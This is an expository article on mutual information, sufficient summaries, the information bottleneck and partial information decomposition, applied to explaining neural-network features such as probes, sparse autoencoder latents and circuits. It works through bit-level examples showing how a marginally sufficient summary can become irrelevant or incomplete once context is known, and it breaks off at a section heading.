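# Synergistic Information and Why Feature Summaries Fail Under Conditioning in Neural Networks

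## Features, summaries and information in bits

Averaged over inputs, a feature read from a neural network can carry all the information that the network's activations hold about an output. It can still be incomplete or useless to someone who also knows something else.

Both statements can be true of one feature at once, and information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can be used to describe when. The question comes up in interpretability research, which tries to understand what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. A large network computes too many numbers for anyone to follow, so researchers explain its output using something small, such as one direction or a handful of components.

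### Activations and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers these layers compute are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a long vector of activations for each token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this vector as a shared channel called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any layer the stream equals the input token's vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately.

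Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Researchers therefore look for features, which Barez and colleagues define as geometric structures in activation space that predict a concept and causally affect its expression. The structure is usually a direction, given by a fixed vector φ, and the projection of the activations onto φ measures how strongly the feature is present. There are known counterexamples, so a direction is best treated as an approximation that works for some concepts.

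Refusal is a convenient example. We can compute a direction for it by averaging a model's activations over prompts it refuses and subtracting the average over matched prompts it answers. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto this direction gives a single number. Pushing the activations along the direction can strongly change how readily the model refuses, but the direction need not be the only representation of refusal in the network, or a complete one.

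Four letters keep the pieces apart:

| Letter | Meaning | In the refusal case |
|---|---|---|
| X | the representation: the activations, or a chosen part of them, at some point inside the network | the residual stream at the prompt's last token |
| T | the summary: a compressed function of X | the projection onto the refusal direction |
| Y | the output: the variable to explain | whether the model refuses |
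| C | the context: any other variable that someone may know or hold fixed | an earlier token, another feature, the output of some attention head |

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and criticisms of it, including that it is correlational. The usual linear probe multiplies the activations X by learned weights and adds a constant to get a score, which it turns into a prediction. That score is the summary T, built to predict one property Y chosen in advance. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that later layers use it. Accuracy may also be low only because the probe is too simple.

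A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has several times as many entries as the vector has dimensions. Training rewards a close reconstruction of the vector and a small number of active entries. In one common variant, researchers typically allow between 32 and 150 active entries at a time. Each entry with its activation value is a latent, and people label latents by looking at the texts that activate them most. The summary can be one latent or the whole short list of active ones. Since the training objective does not include the output, a latent is not guaranteed to hold the information that matters for any particular Y.

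Circuit explanations summarise the computation. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers single out as carrying out some behaviour. Given the sequence A B C A B, for instance, many models predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head writes each token's identity into the next position, so that the position of C also holds a trace of B, and a second head at the later B finds that trace and attends to C. Researchers test such accounts by patching: they replace a component's activations with those from another input and measure how the output changes. Here T consists of the activations of the circuit's components, and the explanation drops the rest of the network. (Circuit researchers call a circuit "sufficient" if the behaviour survives when everything outside it runs on activations from a corrupted input. That differs from the information-theoretic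 sense below.)

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y whose values y have probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, two independent tosses have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone has learned T. Mutual information is the reduction:

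I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when T and Y are independent. For a summary and an output, I(T;Y) is the summary's marginal relevance, the information it gives to someone who knows nothing else. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows C:

I(T;Y|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|T,C).

The summary's conditional relevance is the mutual information between T and Y, computed for each value of C and then averaged, with each value weighted by its probability.

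Let T and C be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 only when both are 1. Then Y is 1 a quarter of the time, and H(Y) is 0.811 bits. Y is certain to be 0 if T is 0 and is a fair bit if T is 1, so the uncertainty left after learning T is the average of 0 and 1 bits, or 0.5 bits. The marginal relevance of T is therefore 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

Now suppose someone knows C. When C is 0 the output is 0 whatever T is, and T adds nothing. When C is 1 the output equals T, and T adds a full bit. The conditional relevance is the average, 0.5 bits, a value that T has in neither context. Here knowing the context raised the relevance of T. It can also lower it: if C were a copy of T, then I(T;Y|C) would be zero. (Synergy and redundancy are the names for what lies behind the rise and the fall.)

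### What a summary can lose

The chain rule says that the information two variables give together equals what one gives alone plus what the other adds to it:

I(T,C;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(T;Y|C).

In the example this is 0.311 + 0.5 = 0.811 bits, which is all of H(Y), because the two bits together determine the output. The sum is the same whichever bit comes first.

The data processing inequality says that a function of X cannot contain more information about Y than X does:

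I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

It holds for any T computed from X, even with random noise added, as long as the noise has no connection with Y. The proof is short and worth having, because it also shows how much a summary loses. Apply the chain rule to the pair X and T in both orders:

I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

Since T comes from X, it adds nothing for someone who has X, so I(T;Y|X) = 0. What remains is

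I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the inequality, and it is exactly the information about Y that the summary has lost.

If each layer depends only on the one before, deeper layers cannot hold more information about the correct label than earlier ones. Yet *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the linear probe, found that linear classifiers separate the classes better at deeper layers. The two results are compatible because mutual information measures everything that any method could recover from a layer, while a linear probe recovers only what a linear classifier can use.

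Bits are also harder to count in a network than with coins. An ordinary network computes its activations deterministically and almost never gives two different inputs the same activations. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues explain in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) that, as a result, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite if the inputs are continuous and equals the entropy of the inputs if they are discrete, whatever the layer. An influential earlier study, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), sorted activations into bins and reported values that changed over training, but later work showed that these values were not estimates of the true mutual information. Ehrlich and colleagues avoid the problem by building networks whose activations can take only a few values, and others add noise to the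 activations. A figure in bits for a trained network therefore depends on how precisely the activations are measured, and it means little unless that precision is stated.

### Sufficient summaries and the information bottleneck

A summary T of X is sufficient for Y if it loses none of X's information about Y, that is, if I(X;Y|T) = 0. By the identity above, this is the same as I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) uses this equivalence to define a good representation. Anyone with a sufficient summary can predict Y at least as well as someone with X. Such a summary is *marginally* sufficient, because the condition assumes a reader who knows nothing besides T.

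X is always sufficient for itself, so the useful question is how small a sufficient summary can be. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, give the answer for the case where the output depends only on the current input: merge two values of X whenever they give the same probabilities for Y. No other summary that keeps all the predictive information has lower entropy. Suppose X now holds both bits of the example. The values 00, 01 and 10 all make the output 0, so they merge, and 11 stays apart. The resulting summary takes 0.811 bits where X took 2, and nothing about Y is missing. The first bit alone is not sufficient, since it loses 0.5 bits. (The second bit was context before and is part of X now. Where the investigator draws the edge of X decides what counts as context.)

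With real activations, hardly any two vectors give exactly the same probabilities for the output, and exact merging saves little. The usual way to look for a small summary is the information bottleneck, from Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*. It chooses T to minimise

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the size of the summary, measured as the information it keeps about X. The second is its marginal relevance, weighted by β, so the method will give up as much as 1/β bits about the output to save one bit of size. At β = 0 the summary maps every input to a single value, and as β grows without limit it approaches the smallest sufficient summary. In the two-bit example, the best summary is a constant when β is below 1 and the merged one when β is above 1, because the merged summary's score of 0.811 × (1 − β) is then less than the constant's score of zero.

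The solution has a form that is easy to read. Each value x goes to a summary value t with probability proportional to

p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Activations that predict similar outputs end up together, however different they look otherwise. What counts as similar depends entirely on the choice of Y. Tishby and colleagues use speech to illustrate this. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps the words, which is all that speech recognition needs, but the relevant variable could equally be the speaker's identity, and then a different part of the signal matters.

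In these definitions, relevance means relevance to a chosen Y alone, since neither the sufficiency condition nor the bottleneck objective includes the context C. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013) describes the original method as one for two given variables, one to compress and one to predict, and proposes an extension to more. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) lists several later extensions, including the conditional entropy, multi-view and distributed bottlenecks. But the original definition remains in use. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, states sufficiency as I(X;Y|T) = 0, with no further variable. Adding a second variable also does not always capture the effects of context. Federici and colleagues work with two views of the same object, but they assume that each view adds no information about the label once the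 other is known, so context can only make a view redundant.

The omission affects what a summary discards as well as how people score it. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) call a variable N a nuisance if it affects the data and I(Y;N) = 0. They show that a sufficient summary is as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it is minimal, up to a usually small residual. Searching for the smallest sufficient summary therefore also favors summaries that ignore nuisances. A random decryption key is a nuisance by this definition, because it changes the ciphertext but gives no information about the message on its own.

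## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Like the key, the ciphertext alone gives no information about the message, but the two together give all of it. If the sender had instead put a copy of the plain message in each of two envelopes, either envelope would have been enough and the other would have added nothing. Most real cases mix these two situations, and mutual information alone does not show how much of each is present.

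Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to take such mixtures apart, which researchers call partial information decomposition (PID). It splits the information that several variables, the sources, give about another variable, the target. (The words imply no causal direction.) Here the sources are the summary T and the context C, and the target is the output Y. The information then has four parts:

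- redundant information, which T and C each give on their own
- information unique to T, which C does not give
- information unique to C, which T does not give
- synergistic information, or synergy, which is available only from T and C together

### Three equations for four parts

Someone who sees only T gets the redundant part and the part unique to T. The same goes for C, and someone who sees both gets everything:

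I(T;Y) = redundant + unique to T

I(C;Y) = redundant + unique to C

I(T,C;Y) = redundant + unique to T + unique to C + synergistic

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which we can compute from the probabilities. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so three equations are not enough to determine them. We have to define one of the four, usually the redundancy, and the equations then give the other three.

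Some useful facts follow before anyone chooses a definition. By the chain rule, the conditional relevance I(T;Y|C) equals I(T,C;Y) − I(C;Y). Subtracting the second equation from the third therefore gives

I(T;Y|C) = unique to T + synergistic.

Marginal relevance is redundancy plus unique information, and conditional relevance is unique information plus synergy. Learning the context takes away what C already gives and adds what only the combination gives. The unique part appears in both, so it cancels when we subtract:

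I(T;Y) − I(T;Y|C) = redundant − synergistic.

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) derives this identity from the equations alone, so it holds for every measure that satisfies them. The left-hand side is the co-information of the three variables.

In the previous section's example, where Y is 1 only when both bits are 1, the marginal relevance of T was 0.311 bits and the conditional relevance was 0.5 bits. Synergy therefore exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits under any definition. If no part is negative, redundancy is at most the 0.311 bits that T gives about Y, so synergy is between 0.189 and 0.5 bits, and its position in that range depends on the definition. If I(T;Y|C) is zero and no part is negative, T has no unique information and there is no synergy.

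Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, object to using the same unique-information term in both equations. They argue that a source's contribution depends on what the observer already knows, so T's unique contribution may differ before and after the observer sees C. They also reject the idea behind the equations that amounts of information overlap like areas in a diagram. If they are right, the four names need revising, but the values of I(T;Y), I(T;Y|C) and the difference between them do not change.

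### A definition from decisions

Bertschinger and colleagues start from a decision problem. Someone must choose an action whose reward depends on Y, and may look at T or at C but not at both. T has unique information if, for at least one choice of actions and rewards, looking at T pays more on average than looking at C. Since nobody in this story ever sees T and C together, the answer depends only on how T relates to Y and how C relates to Y. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require that the *amount* of unique information depend on nothing else, and they define

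unique to T = min I_Q(T;Y|C),

where the minimum runs over all joint distributions Q of T, C and Y that give the pair (T,Y) its true probabilities and the pair (C,Y) its true probabilities. Q may link T and C in any way that respects these two tables.

The definition takes a minimum because the conditional relevance for each Q is the sum of a unique part, which the requirement makes the same for every Q, and a synergy, which varies. The unique part can therefore be at most the smallest of these sums, and the definition sets it to that maximum. This amounts to assuming that synergy can never be proved from the two pair tables alone. The other parts follow by subtraction, and none of them can be negative. The unique part is zero exactly when processing C with some added randomness could produce a variable that relates to Y just as T does.

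*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, a review by Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), reports the criticism that the requirement can introduce correlations between the sources that are not in the data. It adds that replacing the decision problem with a broader class of games leads to cases that violate the requirement.

### Four cases with fair bits

**A copied bit.** Let T be a fair bit, and let C and Y be copies of it. T gives 1 bit of information about Y on its own and 0 bits once C is known, a difference of 1 bit. T and C together also give 1 bit about Y, so all of the information is redundant.

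**XOR.** Let T and C be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. T and C could be a one-bit ciphertext and its key, with Y as the message. Knowing T leaves Y a fair bit, so the marginal relevance of T is zero. Knowing C as well determines Y, so the conditional relevance is 1 bit. Since T alone gives no information about Y, its redundant and unique information are both zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

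For AND, where Y is 1 only when both bits are 1, the equations allow a range of values, so we need the definition. Choose Q so that C is a copy of T. When both are 0, let Y be 0, and when both are 1, let Y be a fair coin. The pairs (T, Y) and (C, Y) then have the same probabilities as under AND, because T is 1 half the time and Y is 1 in half of those cases. Since T and C are equal under Q, the summary T adds nothing once the context C is known, so I_Q(T;Y|C) = 0 and the unique part is zero. All 0.311 bits of marginal relevance are therefore redundant, and all 0.5 bits of conditional relevance are synergistic.

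Now let Y be the sum T + C, where T and C are again independent fair bits. Y is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Knowing T leaves two equally likely values of Y, or 1 bit of entropy, so the marginal relevance of T is 0.5 bits. If C is already known, T provides 1 bit. T and C relate to Y in the same way, so the copying argument applies again and neither has unique information. The redundancy is therefore 0.5 bits and the synergy is 1 bit.

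| Output | I(T;Y) | I(T;Y\|C) | Difference | Redundant | Unique to T | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.5 | −0.189 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Williams and Beer's original measure gives the same values in all four cases. In the sum, each bit adds the same amount to Y whatever the other bit is. The bits do not interact in that sense, but two thirds of the sum's information is still synergistic.

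AND and the sum also show redundancy between statistically independent sources. Under AND, a zero in either bit establishes that the output is 0, so each source can provide the same information about Y even though neither carries information about the other. Researchers call this mechanistic redundancy, as opposed to source redundancy, which comes from correlation between the sources. They disagree about how much mechanistic redundancy to allow.

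### The quarrel over two independent bits

Let T and C again be independent fair bits, and let the output be the pair Y = (T,C). T gives 1 bit of information about Y whether or not someone knows C. The difference between the two cases is zero, so redundancy equals synergy, and the equations allow their shared value to be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy. For each value of the output, it takes the smaller of the average drops in surprise from knowing T and from knowing C, then averages the results over the output values. Here every output value has probability ¼, or 2 bits of surprise. Knowing either source raises the probability to ½, which removes 1 bit. The redundancy is therefore 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. The minimum-mutual-information rule, which sets redundancy to the smaller of I(T;Y) and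 I(C;Y), gives the same split.

Bertschinger's definition gives zero redundancy and zero synergy. Y now determines both bits, so the two pair tables fix the whole joint distribution and allow only one Q. The minimum is therefore the true conditional relevance, which gives T 1 bit of unique information. C also has 1 unique bit.

*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2024) describes a redundancy measure that gives a value in between. It compares the probability of the actual output before and after an observer learns that T has its actual value *or* C has its actual value, without learning which. In this example, that information leaves three of the four outputs possible. The actual output's probability rises from ¼ to ⅓, and redundancy and synergy are both log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits.

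Most people first assume that two unrelated bits cannot share information about a target that is just the pair of them. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, describes two properties that formalize this intuition. The identity property requires the redundancy between T and C about the pair (T,C) to equal I(T;C). The weaker independent identity property requires only that this redundancy be zero when T and C are independent. Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, object that the original measure and the minimum rule compare how much information the sources give without checking whether it is the same information.

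The reply is that the labels of Y don't matter in information theory. If we call the four outputs a, b, c and d, they no longer look like pairs. T and C each rule out two of the four, and there is always one wrong output that both rule out. On this view the sources do share something, and the intuition that they provide separate bits comes from how we built the example, which the probabilities don't record. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, 13 give zero redundancy for this example and six give some.

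Even measures that agree on zero redundancy in this example can disagree after a small change to it. Suppose the case where both bits are 1 is removed and the other three are equally likely. Kolchinsky's redundancy measure still gives zero, which leaves 0.918 bits unique to each source. Together these exceed the 1.585 bits available, and Gomes and Figueiredo point out that subtraction then yields a synergy of −0.251 bits. Under Bertschinger's definition, redundancy is 0.251 bits because the two bits are now correlated, and synergy stays at zero. Kolchinsky does not calculate synergy by this subtraction. Kolchinsky's framework defines the union, the information that at least one source gives, separately from the redundancy, and defines synergy as the information not in the union. The parts therefore no longer have to add up to the total.

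### Three or more sources

With three sources, new kinds of part appear, such as information available both from source 1 alone and from sources 2 and 3 together. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, list the possible parts using yes-or-no tables. Each table shows which groups of sources provide a given part. The empty group provides no parts, the full group provides every part, and a group that provides a part still provides it when more sources are added. Each table that obeys these rules describes one part.

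| Sources | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

For eight sources the count passes 5 × 10²², so nobody will compute a full decomposition over the neurons of a layer.

Williams and Beer order the parts in a lattice, from information that every source provides on its own at the bottom to information that requires all the sources together at the top. A redundancy measure gives each position a total that includes everything below it. Subtracting the lower parts from each total, starting at the bottom, gives the part at that position. For two sources, this is the subtraction in the three equations.

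Reasonable requirements on the running totals conflict. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that the two-source definition above has no extension to the lattice that keeps every part non-negative. For example, take two independent fair bits and their XOR as the sources, and let the target be all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target holds only 2 bits of information, while each of the three sources gives 1 bit. If no part can be negative, at least one pair of sources must overlap. But any two of the sources are independent, and the target is a relabelling of that pair, so requiring zero redundancy for two independent bits implies that no pair overlaps.

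Matthias and colleagues show that this argument requires few assumptions. For three or more sources, no decomposition has all three of these properties: non-negative parts, zero redundancy for independent bits, and values that stay the same when the outcomes are relabelled. A decomposition can have any two of them.

Their main result, from December 2025, applies to two or more sources and does not involve the contested rule about independent bits. It concerns the target chain rule, under which redundancy about a two-piece output (Y₁, Y₂) equals the redundancy about Y₁ plus the redundancy about Y₂ given Y₁. Mutual information obeys such a rule. Let T and C be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the output be (T, Z).

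1. Start with T. The context is independent of T, so the sources share nothing about it. For someone who knows T, the source T is a constant and gives nothing about Z, so again they share nothing. The total is 0 bits.
2. Start with Z. Each source is independent of Z, so they share nothing about it. For someone who knows Z, however, T and C determine each other, and both give T completely. They share 1 bit, and the total is 1 bit.

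The output is the same in both calculations, apart from the order in which we list its pieces. So no measure can satisfy the target chain rule, keep every part non-negative, and stay the same under relabelling. The example is the disputed one in different notation, because T and Z together determine C, and the chain rule produces both of the disputed answers.

A redundancy measure that keeps the other two properties cannot be computed one piece at a time for a composite output, such as two successive tokens. Liardi and colleagues warn that such an analysis depends on the order of the pieces and does not combine into a result about the whole. The inconsistency does not affect the two-source equations or the identity above.

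Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 measures and find no consensus on which is best. They checked each measure against about twenty properties and used an automated theorem prover to search for the largest compatible sets. With two sources, keeping Williams and Beer's axioms for redundancy requires dropping only the target chain rule. With more sources, one must also give up non-negative parts, invariance under relabelling, or the rule about independent bits. Either of the last two choices also requires giving up a symmetry property that none of the 19 measures has. Bertschinger's measure satisfies 16 properties, the most of any measure, but is defined only for two sources.

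They advise choosing a measure by purpose. Someone who reads the parts as amounts that a receiver could use needs them to be non-negative. Someone who reads them as changes in belief can accept negative values as misinformation, and can then use the target chain rule. The shared-exclusion measure takes the second approach, which makes redundancy negative in XOR. Learning that at least one of T and C has its actual value lowers the probability of the correct output from ½ to ⅓. Redundancy is therefore −0.585 bits, each source has 0.585 unique bits, and synergy is only 0.415 bits. A synergy value means little unless the measure is named, but redundancy minus synergy can be reported without naming it, because the identity still requires the difference to be −1 bit.

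### Cheaper quantities

Several quantities avoid the choice of measure because they use only entropies. The simplest is the co-information, which for two sources is redundancy minus synergy. (Williams and Beer use the opposite sign and call it interaction information.) It cannot detect a mixture of equal redundancy and synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) gives an example in which the output consists of three fair bits. One source holds the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit scrambled by XOR with a random key. The other holds the second bit and the key. The first bit is unique, the second redundant and the third synergistic. The marginal and conditional relevance of the first source are both 2 bits, so the co-information is zero, as it would be if all the information were unique.

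With three sources, even the sign of the interaction information no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Williams and Beer compare an output that is the XOR of three independent bits, which is pure synergy, with an output that all three sources copy, which is pure redundancy. The interaction information is +1 bit in both cases.

The O-information repairs this particular fault. For variables V₁ to Vₙ it is

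Ω = (n − 2) H(V₁,…,Vₙ) + Σ [H(Vᵢ) − H(all except Vᵢ)],

and for three variables it equals the co-information. Counting the output as a fourth variable, the copied bit scores +2 and the three-bit XOR −2. A positive value means that redundancy dominates and a negative one that synergy does, but a mixture can still cancel to zero. The O-information also treats all variables alike and has no target. Three identical activations and an unrelated output score +1, although the activations say nothing about that output.

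Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, look for combinations of parts that come out the same under every measure. One is the average degree of redundancy. The degree of a part is the number of single sources that give it, and the average weights each part by its share of the total. With the representation X split into components X₁ to Xₙ, it is

r̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y).

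The formula works because the sum in the numerator counts each part once for every component that gives it. Their other invariant, the average degree of vulnerability, counts for each part the components whose loss would make it unavailable:

v̄ = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other components) / I(X;Y).

When two sources both copy the same target bit, r̄ = 2 and v̄ = 0, while XOR has r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 2. For the two independent bits, both averages are 1 whether we describe the information as two unique bits or as one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, so the invariants cannot show which description is right. With two sources, r̄ and v̄ always add up to 2, so v̄ adds nothing once r̄ is known.

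With more than two sources, synergistic information can survive the loss of any one source. For example, suppose that any two of three components give some information, but no single component does. This information counts as zero in both the average degree of redundancy and the average degree of vulnerability, because no single component gives it and losing any one component doesn't remove it. The average degree of redundancy doesn't distinguish information that takes two components from information that takes fifty. The average degree of vulnerability doesn't distinguish among the parts that survive any single loss.

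The redundancy–synergy index, an older quantity from neuroscience, is the sum of the components' individual mutual informations minus their joint mutual information. Gutknecht and colleagues explain it using the same degrees, with each part weighted by its degree minus one. One bit copied across five components therefore adds 4 to the index and offsets four bits of synergy, so a positive index does not show that most of the information is redundant. All of these quantities take far less computation than a full decomposition. The two invariants need about one mutual information per component plus the joint one, and Gutknecht and colleagues have already applied them to trained networks.

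### Estimating the parts from activations

Activations are continuous, but most PID measures apply only to discrete variables, as Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues note. One workaround is to sort the activations into bins or clusters. Halder and colleagues do this to study how consecutive steps in a language model's written reasoning contribute to its final answer. They convert the steps into vectors, discretize them, and apply Bertschinger's definition.

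Binning affects the kind of information as well as the amount. Suppose that A and C are independent fair bits, that Y is their XOR, and that an activation has the value 2A + Y, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The activation's exact value determines the output Y, and its one bit of information about Y is unique. If we sort the values into a low bin (0 and 1) and a high bin (2 and 3), the bin determines only A, and the same data show one bit of synergy with C. Synergy between two coarse readings may disappear when we measure one of them more finely.

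Another option is to assume that the variables are jointly Gaussian. Liardi and colleagues report that, for two sources and a single output variable, several of the competing measures, including Bertschinger's, then reduce to the minimum-mutual-information rule. This makes the calculation easy and those measures agree, but the rule always assigns zero unique information to whichever source gives less information about the output.

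Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues extend the shared-exclusion measure to continuous variables directly, with an estimator that uses distances between neighbouring data points. The measure needs the probability that "T is near this value or C is near that one", which is defined only once we say how near, and how a small step in T compares with a small step in C. The result therefore depends on the relative scale of the sources, as it would if one recorded body heights in centimetres and the other in feet. They suggest rescaling the variables to a common spread, or replacing each value by its rank when precision follows the density of the data. Two activations with different ranges have no natural common scale, so here too the result depends partly on the analyst's choice of scaling.

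Estimating information from a finite sample makes synergy look larger than it is. Estimates based on counting how often values occur together are too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of possible combinations. For example, suppose two activations are unrelated to a yes-or-no output, and each is sorted into ten equally full bins over 1,000 inputs. Each activation will appear to give a little under 0.01 bits about the output, and the pair, with its hundred combinations, about 0.07. The difference of about 0.06 bits can be mistaken for synergy. Shuffling the outputs among the inputs and repeating the estimate shows how large this error is in a given data set.

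## How a complete summary fails once context is fixed

A marginally sufficient summary T predicts the output Y as well as the whole representation X does when nothing else is known. Once the context C is also known, T can fail in two ways. Redundancy between T and C can make T irrelevant, because C already provides the information T gives about Y. T can also become incomplete through synergy between C and a detail of X that T left out, because knowing C makes that detail informative.

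The conditional relevance I(T;Y|C) measures how much T still adds. Incompleteness is a separate quantity, I(X;Y|T,C), which is the information X would add for someone who already has T and C. It equals a difference between two conditional relevances, because T is a function of X and the chain rule gives

I(X;Y|T,C) = I(X;Y|C) − I(T;Y|C).

We can call this difference the gap. If X, T, C and Y are all copies of one bit, neither T nor X adds information about Y for someone who knows C, so the gap is zero and no other summary of X would do better. A positive gap means that a better summary of X exists for someone who knows C.

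### Three bits and four contexts

Let A, B and K be independent fair bits. The representation is X = (A, B), and the output is the pair Y = (A, B xor K).

A more concrete example is a language model that reads a statement and then a yes-or-no question about it. A is the language of both the statement and the model's reply, English or French. B records whether the statement is true. K records whether the question is "Is it true?" or "Is it false?", each of which appears half the time. The answer in the reply, yes or no, depends on B xor K. X is the model's activations at the end of the statement, before it reads the question.

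Without the question, knowing whether the statement is true doesn't help predict whether the reply will be yes or no. The only information X gives about Y is therefore the language, which is 1 bit, and the summary T = A keeps all of it. T is also the smallest sufficient summary, since both values of B lead to the same probabilities for Y. B counts as a nuisance by Achille and Soatto's definition, because it affects the representation and is independent of the output. By every criterion in the first section, B should be dropped.

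If someone knows the question, so that C = K, the two bits of X determine the whole reply and give 2 bits of information about it. The summary T still gives only 1 bit, half of what X gives.

Next, let the context include the language as well, so that C = (A, K). T now gives 0 bits, because its only content is already known, while the discarded bit B gives 1 bit.

| Already known | A (the summary) | B (the discarded bit) | X (both bits) | Gap |
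|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A and K | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The summary becomes irrelevant but not incomplete when only A is known, incomplete but not irrelevant when only K is known, and both when A and K are known. In the last case the total is misleading, because X gives 1 bit about the output Y both when nothing is known and when A and K are known, but it is a different bit. The co-information of X, C and Y is zero because 1 bit of redundancy cancels 1 bit of synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues include this case in their table of examples, with the same values. They also prove that the parts of their decomposition add up over independent subsystems, which here are the copied bit A and the XOR of B and K.

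The failure also occurs when the questions are not perfectly balanced. Suppose only 45% of them ask "is it false?". The truth of the statement then gives 0.007 bits about the reply, so T = A keeps 1 of the 1.007 bits that X gives, which is more than 99%. Most people would accept such a summary, and few experiments could detect what it lacks. But the gap is still a full bit for someone who knows the question, so a small marginal loss puts no useful limit on the conditional loss.

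The gap does not grow steadily as the context grows. If someone who knows K also learns B, the gap closes, because the context now supplies the missing detail. A gap can also depend on knowing several variables together. If K is replaced by the XOR of two independent fair bits, K₁ and K₂, a gap of 1 bit appears only when both bits are known, so checking a summary against one context variable at a time would miss it.

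### What determines the size of the gap

Take the information that X gives about the pair (Y, C) for someone who has T, and expand it with the chain rule in both orders:

I(X;Y,C|T) = I(X;Y|T) + I(X;C|T,Y)

I(X;Y,C|T) = I(X;C|T) + I(X;Y|T,C)

The two right-hand sides are equal, so

I(X;Y|T,C) = I(X;Y|T) + I(X;C|T,Y) − I(X;C|T).

This holds for any summary of X. If T is marginally sufficient, I(X;Y|T) is zero, and the gap is

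I(X;Y|T,C) = I(X;C|T,Y) − I(X;C|T).

Both terms on the right measure the connection between the context and whatever X contains beyond T. The term I(X;C|T,Y) measures it when the output is known, and I(X;C|T) when it is not. Their difference is how much learning the output strengthens that connection on average, so it is zero when the average strength is unchanged.

In the example with C = K, the truth of the statement and the form of the question are unrelated, so I(X;C|T) is zero. Once the reply is known, each determines the other. For example, if the answer was yes and the statement is false, the question must have been "is it false?". The information they share rises from 0 to 1 bit, and this increase is the gap. Car faults are similar. A dead battery and a blocked fuel pump are unrelated, but if the car won't start and the battery is fine, we suspect the pump.

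Since the gap cannot be negative, learning the output never weakens the connection when T is marginally sufficient. It can for other summaries, as when context completes an incomplete one. If Y = (A, B), then T = A lacks one bit, and the context C = B supplies it.

Writing the two terms as entropies and regrouping them gives the gap in a second form:

I(X;Y|T,C) = I(C;Y|X) − I(C;Y|T).

The gap is the information that the context C adds about the output Y when X is known, minus what it adds when only T is known. It therefore cannot exceed the first of these terms, I(C;Y|X). That term is zero if X determines Y or if C is a function of X, so in both cases every marginally sufficient summary stays complete. Fixing one feature of an activation vector can make another feature of that vector irrelevant, but it cannot make a sufficient summary of the whole vector incomplete. A gap requires a context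 that adds information from outside X about an output that X leaves uncertain. In the example, the question arrives after the activations in X, which contain no information about it.

### Why the missing information is synergy

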